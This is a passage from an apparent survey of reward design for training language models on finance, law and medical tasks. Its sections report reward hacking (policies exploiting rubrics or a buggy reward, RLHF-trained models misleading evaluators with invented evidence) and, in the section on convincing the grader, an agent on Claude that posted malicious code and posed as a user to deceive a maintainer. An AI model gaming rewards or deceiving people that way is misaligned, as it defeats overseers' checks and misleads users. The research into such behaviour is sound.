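Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout. Early stopping requires a signal that the peak has passed, which could come from a stronger judge or perhaps from the self-internalization gap. Dropout is still useful without such a signal, and it adds almost no overhead because it requires no extra calls to the judge.

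Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and it improved results further in both fields at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made results worse. In medicine, it averaged 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary rubric.

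Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Claude also graded with rubrics, though not the ones used in training. The scores therefore show that the policy depended less on one judge and one set of criteria, but dropout can't add criteria that were missing from the rubrics.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing criteria in advance. Their system, RubricArmor, has four steps:

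1. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw.
2. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch it.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks until the system adds a criterion about location.

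The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew in the process, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

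The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small policies, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. It kept its lead on measures that correct for length and formatting, which the researchers call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. But the comparisons used general writing and chat benchmarks, with no professional work in finance, law, medicine or consulting.

The attack can only find flaws that the models can detect. A model that can't identify the filing deadline in a legal case won't generate a memo designed to leave it out. For professional work, experts could help with the second step by judging which flaws in specific bad answers are serious. This is probably easier than imagining every way an answer could fail.

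### Revising rubrics and adding penalties

Even with a good initial rubric, training may produce a fault that nobody predicted. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training when the policy's errors reveal a weakness, while trying to preserve the original rubric's intent. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

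This is the only approach here that can respond to an exploit after it appears, but Shan and Shao warn of drifting criteria, feedback loops and heavy dependence on the evaluator. If the model that revises a legal rubric is biased toward long memos, as the policy is, it may write criteria that reward them.

Developers can also add penalties for faults they already know about. RIFL, a method that Yang, Guo and colleagues describe, appends a fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric. As with any criterion in a weighted sum, the policy can make up for a penalty by earning points on other criteria.

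*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses stricter penalties. Each group of criteria ends with a failure clause, such as one against delaying urgent care, and an answer that triggers it gets no credit for the whole group. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the score by 0.3 points under the ordinary reward but lowered it by 5.8 under the reward with failure clauses. However, training without the clauses lowered the model's score on the physicians' criteria only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs. The clauses clearly change what the reward discourages, but it's less certain how much they improve the trained model.

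No study has compared all these repairs on the same task. Attacking the rubric and adding penalties seem the most relevant to professional work, because they fill gaps in the rubric most directly. Dropout takes little effort to add and mainly limits the damage from long training.

### Training answers to convince the grader

All these experiments involve small models whose tricks are fairly easy to spot. A more capable model might learn to write answers that look right even to a careful expert. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings shape the reward. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he raised a broader version of this concern, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and people can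 no longer stop them.

Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that part of the problem is that training rewards a high score instead of real help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude during a safety evaluation. It posted malicious code, then created a second identity, posing as a user, to persuade the software's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task, not its grader, so the case shows that an AI system can try to deceive people, but not that training on grades caused this.

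In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check each answer from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some of the trained models' answers used invented or selective evidence, and some of their incorrect programs passed the evaluators' own tests.

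A professional with several hours would catch more of these errors than someone with a few minutes, but training can't give every answer that much expert attention. Better graders should help for a while. Introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that they will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

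## Constructing tasks whose answers can be checked

A designer can choose or build tasks whose valid answers someone can determine before training starts, rather than use rubrics and judges to grade existing professional tasks. This makes it harder for a policy to score well by pleasing the judge, but it excludes a good deal of professional work.

### Multiple choice and single numbers

The simplest approach is to restrict the form of the answer. *FinForge* (Matlin, Theerthala and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn financial documents into about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The model looks for an idea worth testing, such as a cause and its effect, plans the answer, and writes a question with one correct option and several plausible wrong ones. A second model rejects questions that are unclear, inconsistent, irrelevant, too easy or impossible to answer without other documents.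 Leading models got nearly 80% right. On *FinExam-10K* (2026), a newer set of 10,198 exam-style finance questions, the best of 17 models got 85.29% right, but none got more than 34.68% of the hardest group right.

Multiple choice makes grading trivial because the question supplies the possible answers, but an analyst valuing a company has to come up with possible growth rates and the reasons for them. A policy can also find the right option by eliminating the others or by guessing, and it would receive the same reward as if it had worked out the answer.

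*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the professional work in its tasks. An agent receives a collection of real documents from one of eight fields, including finance, law and healthcare. The collection is too large to read in full, so the agent has to find scattered figures, reconcile their units and definitions, and calculate a single number, which code compares with the answer key. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% of the 362 questions correctly, but only 41% of those in finance.

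Guo and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer without the documents, and then those that three models all answered correctly. The second filter makes the benchmark harder, but it also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, since good models rarely match a wrong key. The later checks, first by an AI agent and then by people, were therefore essential.

The researchers chose this format to measure search and reasoning precisely, and leave measuring the quality of open-ended work to other benchmarks. They could use this format to ask how many blenders Brazilians bought last year, but not whether an appliance manufacturer should enter the market.

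### Loan conditions as formulas

Some professional rules are precise enough to translate into logic. Loan agreements contain *covenants*, conditions the borrower must keep meeting, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. *FormaFin* trains small models to translate each covenant into a formula, and a program called a solver then applies the formula to the borrower's figures.

Suppose a covenant limits debt to 3.0 times annual earnings, and the borrower has $294 million of debt and $100 million of earnings. The solver can compute the answers to three questions that a lender asks every quarter: whether the borrower complies (it does), how far its earnings could fall before it broke the covenant (2%), and how much more it could borrow ($6 million).

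Training begins with imitation of 789 formulas that a stronger model wrote. GRPO then rewards the small model using only the limits stated in the covenant, so nobody has to supply a correct formula. The solver tests each formula at the limit and 2% to either side, which in this case means ratios of 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06. A borrower at either of the first two ratios must be able to comply, and one at the third must be in breach. The reward is zero if the solver can't read the formula or the formula changes the required list of inputs. Otherwise it is

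reward = 0.3 + 0.7 × (share of tests passed)

| Formula | 2.94 | 3.00 | 3.06 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at most 3.0 times earnings (correct) | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| Debt less than 3.0 times earnings | pass | fail | pass | 0.77 |
| Debt at most 3.5 times earnings | pass | pass | fail | 0.77 |
| Debt at most 3.05 times earnings | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |

As the last row shows, a small enough error can pass the tests. A formula that uses the wrong financial item can also pass.

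The researchers tested the models on 143 covenants from borrowers that did not appear in the training data. They created 2,527 questions from these covenants by making up figures for the borrowers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model answering directly | 64.8% |
| 70-billion-parameter model answering directly | 79.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter model writing formulas, after imitation | 85.8% |
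| The same, then trained with a language model as judge | 91.4% |
| The same, then trained with the solver's tests | 94.8% |

Training with the judge and training with the solver worked equally well for the first 250 steps. After that, the policy trained with the judge stalled at about 91%, because its remaining errors were small, such as a slightly wrong threshold, and showed up only when someone ran the formula. Such errors matter a great deal to a lender. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 52.2% of questions correctly when the borrower was 1% to 5% beyond its limit, compared with 94.6% when the borrower had plenty of room.

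The policy also exploited an earlier version of the reward, which accepted any list of inputs and didn't fix the reporting date in its tests. After the policy was trained with that version, 48 of the 143 formulas ignored the reporting date, although some covenants' limits change over time.

In practice, a lender has no reference formula to check a model's answer against. *FormaFin* therefore trains two models separately and has the solver try to prove that their formulas always give the same result. The two models agreed on 132 of the 143 covenants. Accuracy was 98.4% on those and 38.4% on the other 11, which the system would send to an analyst. However, 19 of the 132 agreed formulas differed from the reference formula for some dates or figures. Both models had started from the same imitation-trained model, so they could make the same mistake. Pairs of models from different families agreed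 on only 78% to 79% of covenants, but were at least 99.9% accurate on those.

Two language models produced the reference formulas, and the researchers kept only the covenants on which both gave the same reading. This filter favors simple covenants. Accuracy was 88.8% on the 27 covenants with date schedules or special conditions and 96.3% on the rest.

The translation leaves out most of what a lender and a borrower would argue about. The benchmark supplies earnings as a single figure, but in a real dispute the two sides may disagree about whether to exclude the cost of closing a factory. The formula also doesn't help the lender decide whether to waive a breach, renegotiate or demand repayment.

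### Open-ended tasks with generated rubrics

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 browse the web and write research tasks that may have one answer, several valid answers or no fixed answer. The model also wrote tree-shaped rubrics for the tasks, in which broad requirements branch into specific ones. For open-ended tasks, it wrote a reference report as well.

Finding a usable reward took three attempts. When a judge graded each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, about half of the reports scored close to the maximum. When it had to say whether the policy's report beat the reference, the answer was nearly always no, because the policy was still weaker than the model that wrote the reference. In the final version, the judge scores both reports on every criterion and the system calculates the policy's share of the combined score:

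share = policy's score ÷ (policy's score + reference's score)

The system converts the share to one of five levels from 0 to 1, then combines it with the fraction of the report's citations that support its claims:

reward = 0.75 × rubric level + 0.25 × rubric level × fraction of citations supported

If the policy's report scores 0.60 and the reference 0.70, the share is 0.46, which earns a level of 0.5. With 80% of citations supported, the reward is 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. The citation term shrinks along with the rubric level, so good citations can't make up for a failed report. The system also removes duplicate citations, so a policy can't raise its reward by repeating a good one, as the model trained on Chinese statutes did.

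Xie and colleagues used 1,133 such tasks for reinforcement learning, which substantially improved results on open-ended benchmarks and slightly lowered them on two benchmarks of difficult questions. But the same process produces the task, the reference report and the rubric, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, nothing checks the report and rubric independently. If Claude misses an important consideration when it designs the task, the report and rubric are likely to omit it too.

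### Writing the question last

Chen and colleagues designed VADE to add that check while still asking for a full written analysis. They rely on professional problems being harder to solve than to check. A solver has to find the relevant evidence among thousands of documents and decide which period, definition and group of loans or customers applies, while a checker who already has the evidence only has to work out what follows from it.

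The system builds a task in five steps:

1. An agent searches public sources, such as company filings or court records, for an analysis that they could support. Another ties each step of it to an exact quotation and lists the values and conclusions a correct answer would need. If the sources don't support a unique answer, the system drops the idea.
2. An agent reopens the sources, looks for omissions that would change the answer and writes a complete reference analysis. Code checks the quotations and repeats the arithmetic.
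3. A second agent receives the objective, the quoted evidence and a neutral description of each required output. It has to derive every output without seeing the reference analysis.
4. A third agent compares the two analyses item by item and returns to the evidence to check any assumptions they share. If a difference comes from a flaw in the task, the system repairs the task. If the second agent made a mistake, the system runs the reproduction again.
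5. An agent writes the question and a *scoring contract*, which lists the required items, the fatal errors that fail an answer outright and the alternatives that graders should accept.

The separate reviews of the question and its grading, described at the start of this report, come after these steps.

Writing the question last helps ensure that the evidence can answer it. When the researchers wrote 20 questions before looking for answers, five needed corrections to details such as a threshold or the basis of a comparison. Only one of the same 20 needed correcting when the question came last. In another question-first case, the second agent reproduced the reference answer, but a public source supported a different answer based on figures for California. The agent couldn't have known this because it had seen only the evidence selected for the question.

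### The bank's loan-loss allowance

In the SouthState question, the solver must judge whether a 33% rise in the bank's allowance for credit losses shows that its loans had become riskier. The solver has to break down the loans first.

| Loans | December 2024 ($ billion) | June 2025 ($ billion) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired, with credit problems at purchase | 0.86 | 3.41 | 19.06% |
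| Other acquired loans | 3.64 | 12.49 | 66.27% |
| Not acquired | 29.40 | 31.37 | 14.67% |
| Total | 33.90 | 47.27 | 100% |

The allowance rose from about $465 million to $621 million, but keeping pace with lending would have required about $649 million (1.3724% of $47.27 billion). The rise therefore doesn't show that the loans were riskier.

The scoring contract lists eight required items, including the loan totals, the allowance as a percentage of loans at each date, and the conclusion. It also lists seven fatal errors, including calling the increase a sign of higher losses and treating the arithmetic in the last column as proof that the acquisitions caused the change. Accepted alternatives include different names for the same loan category.

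All six models in the main evaluation reached the right conclusion but still failed. Three attributed the change in the allowance to the acquisitions, an explanation that Chen and colleagues say the sources don't support. The other three miscalculated the $649 million figure, misstated the allowance for the acquired loans or weren't precise enough.

This strictness can be useful because an analyst who adds an unfounded explanation to a correct calculation may mislead a client. Unsupported facts or inferences appeared in 85.9% of failed finance answers. But it is hard to separate unfounded explanations from imprecise ones. American banks generally have to record an allowance when they acquire loans, so some analysts would probably consider the attribution reasonable, if imprecise. They would consider failing the answer for this fatal error a false reject.

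### How sound the tasks are

The system produced 372 law tasks and 1,000 finance tasks, about one finance task for every 2.9 ideas it considered. At least 76.7% of the finished tasks had needed repairs. Most often the contract didn't match the question. For example, it required something the question hadn't asked for or rejected a reasonable equivalent.

The median task used 24.4 million tokens, which would cost about $49 at an illustrative price of $2 per million. That is far less than the cost of 57 hours of a banker's time, although the banking assignments were longer and produced whole spreadsheets and slide decks.

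Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the finance tasks and found 93.5% sound. Of the 12 confirmed defects, nine were cases of unfair scoring, where the contract required an explanation, figure or date that the question didn't call for. Two tasks relied on evidence published after their cutoff date, and one reference analysis contained a misstatement or omission. The conclusions were therefore more reliable than the requirements for what else a good answer had to include.

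The 93.5% may be slightly too high. One reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged five, with only four in common, so each probably missed some problems. One of them then decided which flagged tasks had real defects. A lawyer who reviewed 50 law tasks found a serious problem in one.

The VADE process improves on asking a model to write tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did most of the work in VADE, wrote 50 tasks directly from the same sources, 16 had defective reference answers, compared with four of 50 VADE tasks.

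### Errors that agents share

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the independent reproduction was worth the extra effort. They took 133 defects it had exposed and gave the unrepaired analyses to two inspecting agents, which could see the conclusions and the evidence. The inspectors found 57% of the defects, partly identified another 11% and missed 32%. They did worst when an analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such cases. An agent that already knows the conclusion can follow each step and agree with it without noticing a different answer that it might have reached by starting from the evidence.

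The comparison is biased toward reproduction because its sample included only defects that reproduction had caught. It also can't reveal errors that both agents made, which are a real possibility when the same model does most of the work at every stage. On *FinExam-10K*, all 17 models failed the same 188 questions, and they tended to choose the same wrong options on hard questions. On the loan covenants, too, agreement between different model families was rarer but more trustworthy than agreement between two versions of one model.

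Chen and colleagues accept that agreement isn't proof, so the comparing agent reopens the evidence and some steps use models from other companies. They say these measures reduce bias but can't remove it. Using a different model family for every reproduction would be a sensible next test.

Checking also needed a strong model. The researchers had Qwen3.8-27B, which passed 34.1% of the finance tasks as a solver, redo 81 steps in the construction of one task. Its output was usable without changes for 27 of them, compared with 57 in the original run. It did well on narrow steps, such as recalculating numbers, but sometimes noticed a conflict in the evidence and explained it away. The gap in difficulty between solving and checking may therefore be smaller for professional analysis than for mathematics, where comparing a result with a known answer takes almost no judgment.

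Models grade the finished answers as well. Two judges rule on every item, and a third settles disagreements. An answer passes only if it has every required item and no fatal error. Finance answers must also pass six general checks, including ones for consistency and units. Across 60 answers, human reviewers agreed with 96.7% of the rulings on individual items but only 81.7% of the verdicts on whole answers. The reviewers rejected six of the 30 answers that the judges had passed.

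### Questions with more than one valid answer

A more basic limitation is that VADE, by design, drops any idea for which the sources don't support a unique answer, and its reviewers block any question that still has materially different defensible answers. *FinFIRST* (2026), a financial search benchmark that more than 50 finance professionals helped to write, similarly revises or excludes questions that are hard mainly because they are ambiguous.

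This is good practice for a benchmark, but it means VADE avoids the problem of several valid conclusions instead of solving it. The accepted alternatives allow different wording, units and rounding, but not a different central conclusion. A question about a company's discount rate, or about whether a client should sue or settle, would normally fail the review.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system can only generate questions whose answers the collected sources determine. They argue that the tasks remain open-ended because solvers have to find the evidence and write a full analysis. They found that adding more required items barely made tasks harder. Models failed on judgments that changed the conclusion, such as which version of a disclosure applied.

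The tasks can include uncertainty when the correct answer is that the evidence is inconclusive. In one, the model must decide whether the customer-retention rates of two software companies, CrowdStrike and Snowflake, show which company does better. The companies define the measure differently, so the correct answer is that nobody can rank them without a common basis. Only one of the six models passed. Recognizing inconclusive evidence is part of professional judgment, but an adviser often has to recommend something anyway, and tasks of this kind don't test that.

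A task designer could make more decisions checkable by stating assumptions in the question, such as the client's budget and tolerance for risk. The question might then have only one correct answer, but the solver would no longer have to choose the assumptions.

### Training on successful attempts

To test the tasks as training material, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to imitate successful attempts at 400 finance tasks. The smaller model had passed none of the 75 test tasks before training, so most of the attempts it learned from presumably came from stronger models.

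| Test | Qwen3.5-27B before | After | Qwen3.5-9B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 held-out VADE tasks, passed in full | 6.7% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same tasks, share of items passed | 70.1% | 85.3% | 40.8% | 73.1% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark v2, passed | 29.6% | 51.9% | 11.1% | 25.9% |
| BigFinanceBench, passed | 14.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| FrontierFinance, passed | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

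The larger model went from passing five of the held-out tasks to 16. The percentages for Finance Agent Benchmark v2 are consistent with a set of only 27 public questions, in which case the model improved from eight correct answers to 14. This improvement is encouraging, but a few questions either way would change it considerably.

The judges only selected which attempts the policy would imitate. Because this was not reinforcement learning, the policy was not optimized against the judges' scores in a way that could expose their weaknesses. Chen and colleagues say the scoring contracts could serve as rewards, but leave that for future work. Rewarding only complete passes would leave a weak model with few groups of attempts whose rewards differ. Rewarding the share of items passed would avoid that, but only if a fatal error still failed the whole attempt.

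The best argument for the method is that both models, trained only on VADE material, improved on benchmarks written by other groups. In law, the smaller model's pass rate on an outside benchmark rose from 47.5% to 63.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tasks teach a transferable procedure. This is plausible, because almost any analyst's assignment requires finding the right filing, matching periods and definitions, and avoiding unsupported claims.

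VADE's finance environment copies the tools of the Finance Agent Benchmark and uses the same nine task categories, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to use those tools and to write answers in the expected form. The researchers didn't run a comparison with models trained on the same number of successful attempts at less carefully checked tasks, which would show how much the verification contributed.

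Better procedure would also improve a company valuation, whichever defensible growth rate the model chose. It is less certain to improve the choice of growth rate. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to imitate valuations selected mainly for clean spreadsheets, its valuations improved even though its assumptions got worse.

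## Learning from expert decisions, real outcomes and other tasks

Constructed tasks leave out questions that the sources can't settle, but clients often pay for help with such questions. A developer can train a model on them without defining a good answer in advance, by rewarding it for making the same decisions as experts or for giving advice that turned out well. Some people expect developers to need less training of either kind, because they think skills learned from mathematics and code will carry over to professional work.

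### Sorting an investor's reading

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a model to sort documents for its investors. In three of the six tasks, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for example whether a central bank's statement signals where interest rates are going. In the other three, it separates boilerplate from new content. Investors find these decisions easy but have trouble explaining them. They would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland and read one about a fall in share prices after he threatened China with tariffs, though both mix politics and finance.

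Given a simple description of each task, leading models averaged about 50% accuracy. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For news articles, they split "relevant" into interesting and uninteresting, because a small company's stock market listing is financial news but matters little to an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s. The best model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% the investors wanted before trusting a system.

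The researchers had bought their training labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. To save expert time, they trained a model on these labels, had it answer the same examples, and sent experts only the examples where its answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it has trained on, the example is probably hard or the label wrong. This method finds isolated errors better than consistent ones. If the labelers had always marked small listings as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no expert would have seen the mistake.

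Ordinary GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open model, from 44.8% to 73.5%. The researchers then made three changes:

- Each batch of training examples came from a single task, and the tasks took turns.
- A different training formula, CISPO, limited how much weight any one token could have in an update.
- The reward fell when the policy's wording drifted from that of a "teacher", an earlier version of the policy. Every 20 steps, the current policy became the new teacher if it had set a record on a separate set of examples.

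| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.5% |
| GRPO with all three changes | 84.7% |
| Without taking turns | 72.2% |
| Without CISPO | 74.6% |
| Without the teacher | 72.4% |

Leaving out any one of the three changes brings accuracy back to about the level of ordinary GRPO. Any two together therefore add almost nothing, and adding the third raises accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The changes may depend on one another, but differences between training runs could also play a part, and the results have no error margins.

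The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best leading model and cost 13.8 times less per task to run. That saving doesn't count the experts' time or the training, so it matters most to a firm with many documents to sort. Stronger general models have come out since the comparison. Thinking Machines, which sells the training service that Bridgewater used, doesn't report how often two investors agree. If they agree on only 85% of documents, the model has little left to learn from their labels.

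### Why labels suit articles better than memos

When an investor labels an article, code can compare that label with any number of the policy's answers, so one label provides all the rewards that GRPO needs for that prompt. A lawyer's approval of a memo applies only to that memo, so if the policy writes 15 more on the same question, someone has to read those too. The approval also doesn't show whether the lawyer liked the choice of precedents, the recommendation or just the clear summary at the top.

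*Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the expert's thinking. The researchers record phone calls in which two hedge fund analysts discuss a company, then break each discussion into themes and specific points. In a task about the satellite company Iridium, one point is that its radio signals get through storms and dense foliage. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks which points an AI agent's analysis makes and whether the documents support them. To pass, the analysis must cover every theme and reconcile conflicting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, passed about one in six attempts across 102 tasks.

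Raising other arguments doesn't change an analysis's score, so an agent that found a better reason to buy the shares than the analysts did could fail. Cho and colleagues define accuracy as closeness to what experts would do, so the score doesn't depend on whether the analysts were right about the company.

### Reward models that learn from comparisons

A developer can also train a reward model to score new answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is labeled better, usually by this rule:

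probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that A is better. Training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons, and the model can then score answers that nobody has compared.

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models for Chinese law. One scores style, another scores the elements of an answer (the parties, facts, statutes and decision), and the third scores the reasoning, including whether its steps are complete and in order. Legal experts helped define these qualities but didn't choose between answers. Coded rules and a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored answers from five language models. The researchers paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones, so the reward models learned to reproduce the automated scoring.

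The researchers used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO. For comparison, they trained other policies with rewards for matching a reference answer.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Elements (out of 100) | Reasoning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| GRPO, matching a reference | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

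The learned reward clearly beat the reference only on elements. This result is fairly convincing because the test compares answers with known statutes, charges, sentences and calculations. The reward model for elements also picked the best of five answers better than its own rubric did (66.3 against 60.3), perhaps because its finer scores break ties. But a general-purpose reward model did better than both, at 68.0.

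The style score measures how closely an answer resembles real court judgments, including their average sentence length of about 65 Chinese characters. The score suits a draft judgment better than a letter to a client. Cai and colleagues trained a separate policy for each quality, so it's unclear what would happen if one policy were trained to improve all three.

### When sound advice ends badly

A reward based on real outcomes, such as whether a client wins or a patient recovers, can penalize good advice, even though it seems to avoid the problem of whose opinion to trust. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of winning $1 million in court, a trial would cost it $100,000 either way, and the other side offers $400,000 to settle. Going to trial is worth $600,000 on average (0.7 × $1 million − $100,000), so if the company can afford to lose, its lawyer should probably advise it to refuse the offer.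 There is still a 30% chance that the company loses and ends up $500,000 worse off than if it had settled, and the reward would then penalize the lawyer's advice even though it was good.

Chance alone doesn't necessarily prevent learning. If the reward favors the wrong advice in 30% of cases, *J* is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, and policies have learned from noisier rewards. But averaging out luck can take many cases. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 1,500 comparable cases per lawyer to distinguish one who wins 60% of the time from one who wins 55%.

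Collecting so many cases is hard because outcomes take time. Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that feedback on a court case or a new business can take months or years, and that nobody can rerun the events thousands of times to find out which action made the difference.

Past records are more plentiful but can mislead. Children whom doctors send to the hospital do worse on average than those sent home, because they were sicker to begin with. A policy trained on recovery rates alone might rate hospital care as harmful. This is called *confounding*, where a third factor, here the severity of the illness, affects both the decision and the result. Adjusting for severity helps only to the extent that the records include what the doctor noticed.

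We also don't know what would have happened if someone had acted differently. When a lawsuit settles, for example, no one learns how a trial would have ended. GRPO would therefore have a reward for only one of the policy's answers.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts avoid this last difficulty. A prediction about a share price normally doesn't affect the price, so a single outcome can score all 16 of a policy's answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a model state the probability of an event and rewards it with the negative Brier score:

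reward = −(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the lawyer in the example had to forecast the trial, the rewards would be:

| Stated chance of winning | Reward after a win | Reward after a loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The honest forecast scores best on average, although the overconfident one scores best whenever the company wins. The score still depends partly on luck, and the same luck affects every answer to a prompt, so training again needs many different events.

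Researchers deal with the delay between a prediction and its outcome in two ways. *FutureWorld* (2026) has agents predict real events and fills in the rewards once the results are known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses dated text and hides everything published after the moment of prediction, while a separate system looks up what happened. Hiding documents isn't enough if the model read about the outcome during its original training. *Going Live with DeepFund for Real-Time Fund Investment Benchmarking* (2025) calls this the "time travel problem" and tests models on live markets instead.

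Rewards based on financial outcomes need further adjustments. *Trading-R1* (2025) subtracts the market's return from the stock's, so if a stock rises 5% while the market rises 7%, a recommendation to buy it counts as a mistake. This corrects for luck from a rising market, but not for luck specific to the company.

*FinSMART* (2026) trains a model to judge whether news articles are good or bad for a stock. Its reward uses the stock's return on the day of publication, which matches the tone of the articles much better than the next day's return does. But some articles report price movements that have already happened, so the model may partly learn to recognize those reports. The researchers test the model's trading on next-day returns, which is a fairer measure of prediction.

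Advice requires more than a well-calibrated forecast. A large company with a 70% chance of winning could be right to go to trial, while a small one with the same chance could be right to settle because it couldn't survive a loss.

### Rewarding each useful question

Professionals usually gather information before they decide, and a reward for the final result doesn't identify which steps helped. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this with simulated patients. A small medical model, MedGemma, could ask about one finding at a time before choosing an action. Its reward was

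reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

The simulator stores each patient's true condition, so this reward is free of the chance and confounding that affect real recoveries. The researchers could also calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

They compared GRPO using this reward alone with a version that also gave credit for every question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In testing, they scored every policy on the original reward alone. The table shows results for patients with chest or abdominal pain. An attempt is "near-optimal" if its reward is within 0.03 of the best strategy's.

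| Training | Average reward | Moderate cases with a near-optimal attempt in 12 | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Credit for useful questions | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Best possible strategy | – | – | 3.8 |

Training only on outcomes raised the average reward but made the model ask fewer questions. In one emergency case, the model most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, which earned a reward of 0.17. The best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which earned 0.83. The outcome reward favored this more careful strategy, but long before the model had learned which questions mattered, it could avoid a 0.03 penalty by skipping a question.

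The average reward in high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098 when training rewarded only outcomes, and stayed about level, at 0.157, when training gave credit for questions. But the test set had only two high-risk patients, so the 35 moderate cases are better evidence.

The size of the extra credit has to suit the task. In a simulation of choosing a drug dose, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units and carried a penalty of 0.03. Multiplying the reduction by 0.03 gives a credit of only 0.01, less than the penalty, and the policy asked 1.2 questions per patient. A multiplier of 0.1 gives a credit of 0.033, and the policy asked 2.7 questions, close to the ideal of 3.0. With a multiplier of 0.2, it asked 4.1. But the average reward was slightly lower at 0.1 than with outcome-only training, and clearly lower at 0.2. Asking questions could help only a little on this task, because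 even the best strategy beat a fixed dose by only 0.075.

Good supervised training didn't protect against the problem either. In a task about renewing prescriptions, a model that had learned from worked examples asked 2.8 questions and averaged 0.195 in high-risk cases. After reinforcement learning with the outcome reward, it asked 1.3 questions and its high-risk average fell to 0.032. With the extra credit, it asked 1.6 questions and the high-risk average fell to 0.043. Its overall average rose both times, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the drop in high-risk cases.

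Murphy and Saenz could calculate how informative a question was because they had set the probability of every symptom. A hospital would have to estimate those probabilities, and a consultant deciding what to ask a client would have even less information to base an estimate on.

### The case for transfer and the case against

Expert labels and real outcomes are both expensive, so it would be convenient if models could learn professional judgment from mathematics and code. Patel describes this as the AI laboratories' main bet. Models that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings may acquire general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

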